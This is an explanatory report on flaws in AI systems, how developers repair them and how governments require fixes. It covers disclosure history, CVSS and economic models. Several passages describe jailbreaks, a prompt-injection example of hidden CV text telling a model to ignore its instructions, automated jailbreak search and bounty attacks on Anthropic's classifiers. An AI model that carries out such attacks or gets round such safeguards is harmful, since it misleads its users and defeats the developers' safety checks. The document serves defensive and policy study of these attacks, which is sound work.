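# Fixing flaws in AI systems before release: the developer's choice and the government's power to require it

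## What counts as a flaw in an AI system, and what counts as fixing it

A flaw in an AI system is any reproducible behaviour that breaks the system's security or safety policy. A chatbot that reveals one customer's data to another has a flaw, and so does one that helps with a cyberattack after its developer has trained it to refuse. Developers search for flaws before and after they release a model. Outsiders search too, either as independent researchers or as reporting partners, meaning customers, investors, contractors or government testers who find a flaw and report it. One government tester in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and tests models under voluntary agreements. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025 and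 tests models before and after release.

Suppose a tester reports, a few days before a launch, that a certain prompt gets a model to write working attack code. The developer usually decides whether to go ahead with the launch, because it has the model and can change it. The tester can publish the finding, and a government can press the developer or, where the law allows, give it an order. A sensible decision depends on what sort of flaw the tester found, how much harm it could do and whether anyone knows how to fix it. People who argue over such cases often confuse these questions.

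The word "flaw" has more than one definition. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared reporting system, defines a flaw as anything that allows a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) defines it as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. This second definition gives the developer some control over what counts as a flaw, because the developer can change it by rewriting its statement of what the model is for.

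A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit. Security teams generally use the word only for harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, as when secrets leak, someone tampers with data or a service stops working. The software company Red Hat applies this definition to the AI models it supplies and does not class harmful output as a security vulnerability. Reporting channels differ in the same way. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 of them and found that Google, for instance, defines four categories of prompt attack, accepts three in its vulnerability programme and sends complaints about harmful content elsewhere. Someone who reports a real flaw may therefore be told, correctly, that it is not a vulnerability.

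### Four kinds of flaw

Some flaws are bugs in the ordinary code around a model. AI is software, as the US standards institute NIST (2025) points out, and it inherits the weaknesses of software, including its reliance on components that other people wrote. Cattell and colleagues point out that NumPy, TensorFlow and PyTorch, libraries that developers use to build and run models, all have entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. As with other software, an engineer corrects the code and users install the new version, without any change to the model itself.

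A gap in a safeguard is harder to close permanently. A safeguard is a measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, or monitoring accounts. A jailbreak is a way to get the model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A narrow jailbreak works only for particular requests or circumstances, while a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests.

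In June 2026, Anthropic had to repair a gap in the filters on its model Claude Fable 5, after researchers at Amazon got the model to identify software vulnerabilities that the filters should have kept it from discussing. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's own account, reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to refuse many requests that were probably innocent, so that a jailbreak that got slightly past them would reach only innocent material. Widening this margin typically catches more attacks but annoys more users. Filters also leave the underlying ability in the model, where another technique may reach it, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible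 to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

In prompt injection, an attacker other than the user hides instructions in material that a model reads, and the model follows them against the user's wishes. The standard example comes from David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025. A recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate has put hidden text in his CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve him for interview.

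The title compares prompt injection with an old attack on databases, in which a hostile visitor types a command into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers fixed that by sending commands and data separately, so the database can't mistake one for the other. A language model receives both as a single run of text and predicts what comes next, so David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully eliminate prompt injection. Developers can lower the odds of a successful attack by training a model to give priority to its proper instructions, or by marking outside text as data. Blocking known phrases does little, because an attacker can reword the instruction endlessly. Limiting what the model can do if an attack succeeds is more reliable. David C recommends, for example, that a model processing a stranger's text have only the stranger's privileges, so an assistant that handles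 email from the public would get no access to sensitive tools. If the remaining risk is still too high, he suggests, the task may not suit a language model. Much of this work falls to whoever builds the application, who may be unable to alter the model.

The last kind is a harmful tendency that a model learned in training. NIST notes that training on very large bodies of text gives a model many tendencies, some of which its developer will not want. Sometimes the training objective is an imperfect stand-in for what the developer meant, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls goal misspecification. As an example of a harmful tendency, Cattell and colleagues imagine a model that an independent auditor has certified as free of demographic bias, but that later turns out to be biased against a group the auditor never examined. No line of code is wrong in this case, and the developer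 may have to retrain the model, change its architecture or redefine its purpose.

A flaw such as bias is also hard to prove. Everyone expects a spam filter to miss some spam, so a single missed message is weak evidence of a flaw. An easy method for getting any message past the filter is much stronger evidence, but bias can rarely be demonstrated that way. Cattell and colleagues warn that a vendor can dismiss a valid report by claiming that the system is within its normal error rate, and that a person looking for flaws can just as easily produce a damning report that reveals none.

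### The responses open to a developer

Remediation removes the cause of a flaw, while mitigation leaves the cause in place but makes the flaw harder to exploit or less harmful. Developers are normally expected to remediate bugs in ordinary code. For flaws in the model itself, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned in earlier work on machine learning that patches often fix the problem only partly and cost money or reduce performance. It advised people who disclose such flaws to prioritise mitigation over patching. Many developers now combine several imperfect safeguards so that one can catch what another misses, a strategy called defence in depth.

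A developer can also leave the model alone and change who may use it. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Another option is to delay the release, but this keeps the model from people who would benefit from it. When Anthropic lacked a precise filter for biology questions, it launched Fable 5 with a deliberately crude one and refined it later, because waiting would have delayed general users' access by weeks or months. The crude filter hindered biologists with legitimate questions. The most drastic response is to withdraw the model. Anthropic took both models offline on 12 June 2026 in response to a US export-control order.

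Finally, a developer can decline to fix a reported flaw because it disputes the flaw, accepts the risk or assigns it to someone else. This is not always negligent. For example, Anthropic does not try to stop people from extracting the standing instructions it gives its Claude models, because it sees no security risk in them and publishes them itself. That reasoning would be much less convincing from a business that kept confidential information in its instructions.

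Most of these responses assume that the developer still controls the model. A developer keeps control when it hosts the model on its own servers or a cloud provider's and users send requests over the internet. It can then change a filter, substitute a retrained version or cut off access for everyone at once. It loses that control if it publishes the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, because anyone can download them and run a private copy. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot reverse the decision. A corrected version helps only those who choose to install it. OpenAI said that determined attackers could retrain its open gpt-oss models to remove the refusals, and that the company could not add safeguards or revoke access. Even well-meaning users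 can weaken a model's safeguards by training it further on harmless data.

Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should act on lower levels of risk before publishing a model's weights than before opening a hosted service. They also see security benefits in publishing weights, because outsiders can inspect the model and defenders can adapt it on their own machines. Flaws are easier to repair in a hosted model, but the repairs are harder to check, which advocates of hosting tend to overlook. Cattell and colleagues observe that users of a hosted model often cannot tell which version they are using, and that after a repair no outsider can reproduce the original problem.

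### Severity and resolvability

A flaw's severity is how much harm it could do and how easily. A flaw is resolvable if the developer can remove it, or reduce it adequately, in a known time and at a bearable cost. Severity doesn't determine resolvability, since a serious flaw can be easy to fix and a minor one can be permanent.

How to rate a flaw's severity is contentious. Red Hat rates flaws from Low to Critical on a technical analysis of the flaw alone, and does not revise the rating if someone releases a working attack. Anthropic's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, which runs from 0 to 4, instead combines four scores: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how little effort an attack then needs, and how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. The main consideration is marginal risk, the harm a flaw adds beyond what people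 can already do with other tools. If a jailbreak adds none, the rating is zero and the scoring stops.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software vulnerability from December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell at that time, when by assumption no other tool could, would rate as severe. The same jailbreak would rate zero today because every security scanner detects the vulnerability, even though the model's behaviour is identical. It is reasonable to measure marginal risk, but doing so makes the rating depend on what rival products can do, which a developer and an outside tester may well disagree about.

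The draft scale also reintroduces resolvability by letting Anthropic raise a rating when no mitigation is available in the near term. This is somewhat reasonable, because a flaw that stays open for a year gives attackers more time than one that is fixed in a week. But a single number then covers two situations that the table separates: engineers need a few days to fix the flaw, or nobody knows how to fix it.

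| | Resolvable | Not resolvable in any known time |
|---|---|---|
| **High severity** | Delay the release until the repair is ready. If the model is already public, mitigate or restrict access at once, then repair. | Hold the model back, withdraw it or limit it to vetted users, unless mitigation brings the remaining risk down far enough. |
| **Low severity** | Repair it in the ordinary course of work. The release need not wait. | Release with the flaw known, tell users about it and watch for misuse. Declining to fix is defensible. |

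A flaw's place in the table depends on the product as well as the model. Prompt injection in a tool that only summarises web pages probably belongs at the bottom right. If the same model is authorised to make payments, the flaw moves to the top right, even though the model hasn't changed. Choosing a column also takes judgement. Whether Anthropic's new classifier resolved the Amazon finding depends on whether one considers the extra refusals acceptable. The developer is best placed to estimate the burden of a repair, but also has to bear it.

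### Who takes part, and when deployment begins

A reported flaw can involve a finder, the developer, a cloud provider that sells access to the model, a business that builds a product on it, the product's users and a government. One organisation can fill several of these roles. Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 jailbreak, its cloud service offers the model to customers, and its chief executive discussed the finding with the White House (Fortune, 2026).

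Different organisations often train a model, host it and build on it, so the one that receives a report may be unable to act on it. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, the product through which the finder reached it and the finder's location, but most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name. Recipients don't pass reports on by default, so a finder whose jailbreak works on five companies' models has to report it five times. Those reports must be private if the finder follows coordinated disclosure, the custom of telling the maker first and publishing after a fix or an agreed deadline. CSET expected vendors to hand more of the burden of protection to users and their security teams, since vendors would often be unable to secure the systems they sold.

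The phrase "before deployment" is also ambiguous, and a promise to fix serious flaws by then means little unless the developer specifies the stage of release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines deployment as putting a system into operational use and making it available to users in real-world settings. That sounds like one event, but developers usually release a model in steps, first to their own staff, then to selected partners as a preview, and then to the public. Some also publish the weights, a few of them on the day of release. Each step exposes more people to any remaining flaw, and once the weights are published, the developer can't correct copies already in circulation. A model can also be at two steps at once. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic opened Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its partners. Both use the same underlying model, so a flaw in it would have reached the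 two groups on the same day, behind very different safeguards.

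## How software makers came to fix reported flaws, 1988 to 2023

Long before anyone reported a jailbreak, software companies and the people who found flaws in their products were arguing over who should learn of a flaw and how long the maker should have to repair it. The customs they settled on began with an emergency on 2 November 1988, when Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself between Unix computers by exploiting weak passwords and flaws in common network software. A widely repeated estimate is that it infected 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet at the time. Programmers at several universities worked out repairs within days but had trouble getting them to administrators, partly because many sites had disconnected from the network. Later that month the US defence research agency DARPA set up a coordination centre, now known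 as CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University to take reports and pass them on.

CERT/CC received reports in confidence, forwarded them to the vendor and usually published nothing until the vendor had a fix, so the vendor could take as long as it liked. Finders who lost patience began posting the flaws they found on mailing lists, especially Bugtraq, which opened in 1993. They called this full disclosure, which meant publishing every detail at once, often with working attack code.

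Supporters of full disclosure argued that attackers might already know of the flaw, that users could protect themselves only if they knew too, and that vendors ignored problems until they became embarrassing. Vendors replied that published instructions for exploiting a flaw help attackers who could never have found it themselves. Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, made this case in an October 2001 essay, *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, and blamed published attack details for worms such as Code Red. But Microsoft had issued a patch for the flaw behind Code Red about a month before the worm infected some 359,000 machines in a single day. Secrecy might have delayed the attack, but so many machines were vulnerable because their owners hadn't installed the patch.

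### Coordinated disclosure and its deadlines

Most finders and vendors eventually accepted coordinated disclosure, which combines a private report with a deadline for publication. The deadline matters because a finder usually can't make a vendor repair a flaw and can only publish it, so a vendor that can postpone publication indefinitely is under little pressure to act. In October 2000 CERT/CC announced that it would publish reports 45 days after first receiving them, whether or not the vendor had a patch. It kept the right to publish sooner if attackers were already using the flaw, or later if the repair was unusually difficult, such as one that required changing a technical standard.

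Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for serious flaws in Google's and other companies' products, adopted a 90-day deadline when it started in 2014. In January 2015 it published a Windows flaw when the deadline passed, two days before Microsoft was due to release the patch, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Microsoft complained that the decision felt less like principle than a "gotcha", and that customers might suffer for it. A month later Project Zero added a 14-day grace period for vendors with a patch already scheduled. Since 2021, if the vendor meets the deadline, it has held back technical details for 30 days after the patch to give users time to install it.

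The deadline seems to have worked reasonably well. Project Zero reported 376 flaws under it between 2019 and 2021. By early 2022, vendors had fixed 351 of them, declined to fix 14 and left 11 open. Vendors took an average of 52 days to fix a flaw in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. These are Project Zero's own figures, and they mostly concern large vendors with full-time security staff who knew that Google would publish the flaws.

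Vendors can't always produce a fix before a fixed deadline. In June 2017 Project Zero told Intel, AMD and Arm about the flaws later named Meltdown and Spectre. These came from the way modern processors save time by carrying out instructions before it is clear whether the results will be needed. Nobody could correct the circuits in chips already sold. Companies that wrote operating systems could only make the flaws harder to exploit, and some of their measures slowed computers down. The finders and vendors agreed to keep the flaws secret and did so for about seven months, far beyond the usual 90 days, until press reports forced them to publish on 3 January 2018. CERT/CC first advised replacing the processors, then dropped this advice as impractical. Intel hadn't warned US-CERT, the government's own response team, and later told Congress that it had seen no sign of anyone exploiting the flaws.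 The customs of the time didn't require Intel to warn the government, which several members of Congress found hard to accept.

Two international standards set out how a vendor should handle a reported flaw. ISO/IEC 29147, first published in 2014, covers how a vendor receives reports, replies to finders and tells users about a repair. ISO/IEC 30111, from 2013, covers the work inside the company, from reproducing the flaw to developing, testing and releasing a remedy. Neither sets a deadline in days. Both are voluntary unless a customer writes them into a contract or a legislature adopts similar duties, as the EU later did in its Cyber Resilience Act.

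Vendors new to this process often react badly, and CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* compares their reactions to the stages of grief. The paper also explains that a company that hosts its software can often update nearly all its customers quickly, while the maker of an embedded device may have to replace the hardware. For AI, CERT/CC found it unclear even what "fixing" a vulnerability would mean.

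### Who decides how serious a flaw is

Vendors receive more reports than they can deal with at once, so they need some way to rank them. Most use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which dates from 2005 and gives each vulnerability a score from 0 to 10. A score of 7.0 or more counts as high and 9.0 or more as critical. The core of it, the base score, combines how easily an attacker can exploit the vulnerability with how much damage a successful attack does. In version 3.1, for a vulnerability whose effects stay within the affected component, the calculation is:

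Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × V × X × P × U

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0.56 for a high loss, 0.22 for a low one and 0 for none. V stands for the route of attack, X for the attack's complexity, P for the privileges an attacker needs and U for whether a user has to help, for instance by opening a file. The base score is 0 if the impact is zero. Otherwise, it is the sum of the two parts, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place.

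Suppose, for example, that a vulnerability lets anyone on the internet take complete control of a server without a password or a user's help. Its impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³), or about 5.87, and its exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.89. These add up to 9.76, so the vulnerability scores 9.8, which is rated critical. If the attacker also needs a user to click on something, U falls from 0.85 to 0.62 and the score drops to 8.8, which is rated high.

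CVSS scores are less precise than their decimals suggest. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Julia Wunder and colleagues asked people who use CVSS at work to score the same vulnerabilities. When 59 of them did so again later, 68% gave different severity ratings than before. A base score also stays the same whether attackers exploit the vulnerability every day or have never tried, and whether the affected computer is in a hospital or a vending machine. CVSS has further measures for current threats and local circumstances, but many organisations use only the base score.

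CERT/CC researchers proposed an alternative in 2019, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which replaces the score with a decision tree. The user answers, in order, whether anyone is exploiting the vulnerability, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, whether success gives partial or total control, and how an attack would affect the public or the organisation's own work. The answers lead to an action, such as deferring the repair, doing it at the next scheduled update, doing it sooner, or dropping other work to do it at once. Because some answers depend on the organisation, a hospital and a small laboratory can correctly reach different decisions about the same vulnerability. Vendors and organisations that run the software use different trees, because vendors decide whether to write a patch and their customers decide whether to install it.

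Neither method specifies who should answer its questions. Under the CVE Program, which gives each publicly known vulnerability an identifying number, many large vendors number the vulnerabilities in their own products and publish their own scores. The US National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs, has often added a separate score, and whoever found the flaw may suggest a third. The vendor knows the code best but has an interest in a low score, while an outsider may not know about a protection elsewhere in the product that blocks the attack. No body has general authority to choose between conflicting scores, so each customer decides which to use.

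Vendors can also decide to leave a reported flaw in place, and the security community accepts several grounds for this. The vendor may be unable to reproduce the flaw, the behaviour may be intended, the fault may lie in another company's component, or the product may be so old that the vendor no longer supports it. Sometimes the vendor agrees that the flaw is real but thinks the repair would do more harm than good. Under its published criteria for Windows, Microsoft intends to issue a security update if a flaw breaks a boundary or feature that the company has promised to defend and is severe enough. Otherwise it may consider a fix for a later version. For example, Microsoft doesn't treat the line between an administrator and the core of Windows as a boundary it must defend, because an administrator already controls the machine.

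A finder who disagrees with the vendor can publish the finding, and the public catalogue can mark an entry as disputed, but the finder has no general right of appeal. Published criteria help because outsiders can at least check whether the vendor applies its own rules.

### The economics of disclosure and liability

Economists have asked whether vendors left to themselves would release and repair software at the right time. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models a vendor that can release a buggy product now and pay to repair it later. Writing a patch costs about the same however many people use it, so a bigger market gives the vendor more reason to release early and repair afterwards. In the model, a monopolist still releases later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. When two vendors compete, the one that offers customers more value always enters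 the market earlier than a monopolist would. Its first version has more bugs, but it also invests more in patches. The result depends on patches arriving and working, which is a reasonable assumption for ordinary code but much less so for a language model.

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models how long a finder should wait before publishing a flaw. A hypothetical planner sets the deadline to keep the total cost to society low, and the vendor then decides when to release its patch. The vendor typically releases it later than is best for society, because it pays for the patch while its customers suffer much of the harm from attacks. The planner therefore shortens the deadline, but only so far, because publishing before a patch exists exposes users to attack. More time doesn't always produce a better patch, so quality alone doesn't justify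 a long deadline. If some users can protect themselves another way, such as by switching off a feature, the planner can shorten the deadline further, though this may hurt users who can't protect themselves.

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, a 2010 paper by Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, measured how vendors respond to publication, using records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq. Disclosure raised the chance that a vendor would patch a still-open flaw at any given moment by nearly two and a half times. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and responded more slowly when someone other than CERT/CC had disclosed the flaw. The records are observational, so part of the difference after disclosure may come from which flaws people chose to publish, but the results are still fairly strong support for deadlines.

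Competition also affects how fast vendors patch. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) examined flaws that several vendors shared, often because their products contained the same code. It found that how long a vendor took to release a patch depended on direct rivals and on companies in other markets with the same flaw.

A patch only protects systems on which it has been installed. Many organisations delay installing patches because they are short of staff, a bad patch once broke something, or they doubt that anyone will attack them. *Security Patch Management* (Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Zhang, 2008) models a vendor that chooses how often to release patches and a customer that chooses how often to install them. In the model, society loses least when the two schedules match, but the vendor and customer may not achieve this on their own. Sharing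 the cost of patching can bring the schedules together. Making the vendor pay for damage can't achieve the best outcome by itself unless the schedules already match.

In *Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?*, August and Tunca (2011) compared three rules a government might impose. Under loss liability, the vendor compensates users for damage from zero-day attacks, which come before the vendor has a patch. Under patch liability, it pays part of users' costs of testing and installing patches. Under a security standard, it has to do a certain amount of security work during development. Users in the model are connected, so one who doesn't patch also endangers the others.

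In the model, loss liability doesn't make society better off when vendors have no time to improve their products. When they do have time, it helps only if zero-day attacks are sufficiently unlikely. August explains why in a short summary, *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies*: a liable vendor may invest more in security, but it also tends to raise prices so that fewer people use the product and fewer can claim against it. If zero-day attacks are rare, a security standard can do better than either form of liability. If they are common and patching isn't too expensive, the best rule makes the vendor pay part of the patching costs.

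These findings apply only partly to AI models. Users of a hosted model install nothing, so much of the coordination problem disappears. A repair still burdens them if it makes the model refuse legitimate requests, as Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 did, and it is unclear how a developer could share that burden. Hosting also affects the vendor. *Patching the Cloud* (2015), by Choudhary and Zhang, starts from the observation that a vendor running software for its customers bears more of the cost of defects than one whose customers run it themselves.

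### A worked example

The following example is invented, but it shows how a developer that calculates correctly can still make a choice that is bad for society.

A developer has a model ready to release and will sell it for 20 weeks, whenever sales begin. A tester has found a flaw that will cause *h* million dollars of harm in each week of sales. A fix costs $6 million, takes two weeks and removes 80% of the harm. Each week of delay costs the developer $5 million and users $3 million. The developer bears a quarter of the harm, through lost customers, compensation and damage to its reputation. It can release the model and leave the flaw, release the model and fix the flaw afterwards, or wait for the fix before releasing.

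If the developer leaves the flaw, the harm is 20*h*. If it releases the model and fixes the flaw afterwards, users suffer the full harm for two weeks and a fifth of it for the other 18, which comes to 2*h* + 3.6*h*, or 5.6*h*. The fix therefore prevents 14.4*h* of harm. Society gains if this is worth more than the $6 million cost:

14.4*h* > 6, so *h* > 0.42

The developer saves only a quarter of the 14.4*h*, or 3.6*h*, but pays the whole $6 million:

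3.6*h* > 6, so *h* > 1.67

If it waits for the fix, all 20 weeks of sales take place at a fifth of the harm, or 4*h* in total. That is 1.6*h* less than under release followed by a fix. The fix costs the same either way, so only the delay remains on the other side. Two weeks at $8 million a week cost society $16 million:

1.6*h* > 16, so *h* > 10

For the developer, the saving is 0.4*h* and the delay costs $10 million:

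0.4*h* > 10, so *h* > 25

| Decision | Society gains if weekly harm exceeds | The developer gains if weekly harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the flaw after release | $0.42 million | $1.67 million |
| Wait for the fix before release | $10 million | $25 million |

When a flaw would cause between $0.42 million and $1.67 million of harm a week, the developer leaves it in place even though it is worth fixing. At $1 million a week, the fix would cut the total cost to society from $20 million to $11.6 million but raise the developer's own cost from $5 million to $7.4 million. When the harm would be between $10 million and $25 million a week, the developer releases a model that it ought to hold back. At $15 million a week, waiting would save society $8 million but cost the developer $4 million. Outside these ranges, the best choice for the developer is also the best choice for society.

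No single share of the harm, charged to the developer, would correct both its decision whether to fix a flaw and its decision whether to delay release until the fix is ready. If the developer paid for all the harm, it would fix flaws that cause more than $0.42 million in harm, as society would want, but it would wait for the fix whenever the harm exceeded $6.25 million. Between that figure and $10 million, it would hold the model back too long because it would count all the harm and ignore users' losses from the delay. If it paid five-eighths of the harm, it would wait at the right point but would not fix some flaws that are worth fixing.

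Each week of waiting avoids 0.8*h* of harm and costs society $8 million, so waiting is worthwhile when *h* exceeds $10 million a week, whether the fix takes two weeks or six. How well the fix works matters much more. If it removed only 40% of the harm, the threshold would rise to $20 million a week. If nobody can fix the flaw, waiting for a repair achieves nothing, and the developer has to decide whether to release the model at all.

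An AI developer's numbers would also be much less certain than these, and it might not know within a factor of ten how much harm a jailbreak will do. The quarter share can also change. Software makers have mostly kept their share low by disclaiming liability in their licences, though Musser (2025) describes renewed interest in a federal law that would make them liable for harm from flawed code. That interest followed the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update to security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The outage is also a reminder that a hurried repair can do harm.

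### How governments came to require fixes

To close the gaps in the example, a government can require repairs after release or control the release. The United States has done both, but only for certain kinds of buyers and products.

In November 2021 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a binding operational directive, BOD 22-01, on software already in use, with a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers were known to be exploiting. Federal civilian agencies had to repair each one by the date in the catalogue. The default was two weeks, or six months for vulnerabilities given an identifying number before 2021. CISA listed a vulnerability only if it had such a number, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy. In the terms of the previous section, it had to be resolvable as well as severe. The remedy could be a patch or a workaround, and where neither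 was available CISA could tell agencies to stop using the product. Agencies had to report their progress, but SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that the directive didn't penalise those that missed a deadline.

On 10 June 2026, CISA replaced this directive with *BOD 26-04*, which sets the urgency of a repair by four questions: whether the affected system is open to the public internet, whether the vulnerability is in the catalogue, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and whether a successful attack gives partial or total control. CISA publishes its answers to the last three for every numbered vulnerability, and each agency works out its own exposure. This takes much of the judgement away from the vendor. It also resembles SSVC much more than CVSS, since the answers lead to a deadline and low-risk repairs can wait.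 CISA says it made the change partly because attackers' use of AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attack on those who haven't installed it.

Neither directive can make a vendor write a patch. The power to issue them comes from a federal information security statute that lets the Secretary of Homeland Security give compulsory directions to civilian agencies. It excludes national security systems and certain systems of the Department of War and the intelligence agencies. No one else has to comply, but Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports that CISA's acting director "strongly encourages all partners" to do something similar.

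The new directive indirectly affects companies that sell to the government. The law firm Wiley explains in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) that it doesn't apply to contractors but tells agencies to review their contracts with them. FedRAMP (2026), which approves cloud services for federal use, went further and made its own matching rules mandatory by 7 December 2026. A cloud company can avoid these rules by giving up its federal customers, but few large ones would.

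The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has more direct power, because a manufacturer needs its permission to sell most medical devices that connect to the internet. The FDA dealt with flaws in such devices even before Congress passed special rules on cybersecurity. In August 2016 the security company MedSec and the investment firm Muddy Waters published claims about flaws in heart devices made by St. Jude Medical, without telling the manufacturer first. Muddy Waters had bet that St. Jude's share price would fall. St. Jude denied the claims and sued. In January 2017 the FDA confirmed vulnerabilities in the company's home transmitter and announced a patch. That August, it approved new software from Abbott, which had bought St. Jude, for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States. Patients had to visit a clinic for the update, which carried a very small risk of disabling the pacemaker. The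 FDA advised them to discuss that risk with their doctors, and for some patients it may have been reasonable to leave the flaw in place.

In December 2022 Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It covers applications submitted from 29 March 2023 for any medical device that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The manufacturer must give the FDA a list of the device's software components and a plan for finding and dealing with vulnerabilities after sale, including a procedure for coordinated disclosure. It must also maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure. It must patch vulnerabilities that pose an unacceptable risk on a regular cycle, and critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible.

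The FDA can refuse an application that lacks this material without examining the device itself. After approval, a manufacturer that doesn't maintain its security processes or provide patches commits a prohibited act under the statute, and the government can take it to court. Unlike CISA's directives, Section 524B binds the company that made the flawed product and lets the government withhold permission to sell until the company has prepared for repairs. However, it sets no fixed deadline for patches, and the manufacturer is the first to judge how serious a vulnerability is. It also doesn't cover devices approved before March 2023 unless the manufacturer applies again, for example to make a major change. For the older devices in hospitals, the FDA still has to rely on its general powers, such as recalls.

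## Whether AI safeguards can be repaired: tests from 2023 to 2026

Rules like the FDA's are based on the assumption that engineers can usually remove a flaw they know about. That assumption is reasonable for bugs in ordinary code, and since 2023 researchers have been testing whether it also holds for jailbreaks and prompt injection. So far developers have made many attacks much harder, but not impossible.

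In 2023 most chatbots relied on their training to refuse harmful requests. That July, Andy Zou and colleagues published a program that searched for jailbreaks automatically. They ran it on open models, and many of the jailbreaks it found also worked on commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Bard. The companies blocked the published examples, but anyone could run the program again to get new ones. The search was slow. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues wrote in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that one short attack took 256,000 queries (500 rounds of 512), and noted that skilled people routinely did better by trial and error.

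Simple attacks often bypassed safeguards. In 2024, UK AISI tried basic jailbreaks on four models, repeating each attack five times. The models gave harmful answers in 90% to 100% of cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Several developers then added classifiers that work alongside the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's version, which starts from a written list, called a constitution, of permitted subjects, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as helping someone purify restricted chemicals. A language model uses the list to generate many sample requests and answers, and Anthropic trains two classifiers on them. One reads the user's request, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it and can cut it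 off partway. When a new threat appears, Anthropic can edit the list and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model.

Sharma and colleagues first invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers estimate that they spent over 3,000 hours trying. Nobody got all ten answers at even half the detail an unguarded model would give, though some people extracted part of the harmful information. The researchers traced one apparent success to a programming error in the software around the classifiers. The prototype refused many more requests than later versions, which made it easier to defend.

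The researchers tested a more practical version on jailbreaks it hadn't been trained on. With the classifiers, the model refused over 95% of them, compared with 14% without. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computing. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration system for a week. Anthropic reported that 339 people took part and four passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

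Further testing found two classes of attack that could beat the 2025 design. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced its two classifiers with one that reads each answer together with the request. This increased the computation needed by half, so they added a lighter first check that passes only suspicious exchanges to the classifier. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a small calculation on signals that the main model already produces, so it adds almost no computation. The table shows how the four systems did against paid attackers. A high-risk flaw is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

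| System | High-risk flaws found | Attempts | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is large and fairly easy to verify, but the evidence that the final version is harder to break is weaker. At the 2025 design's rate, testers would be expected to find between three and four high-risk flaws in 198,000 attempts. If the attempts were independent, they would find one or none by chance about one time in nine. The researchers also changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, although they needed automated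 tools and a lot of effort.

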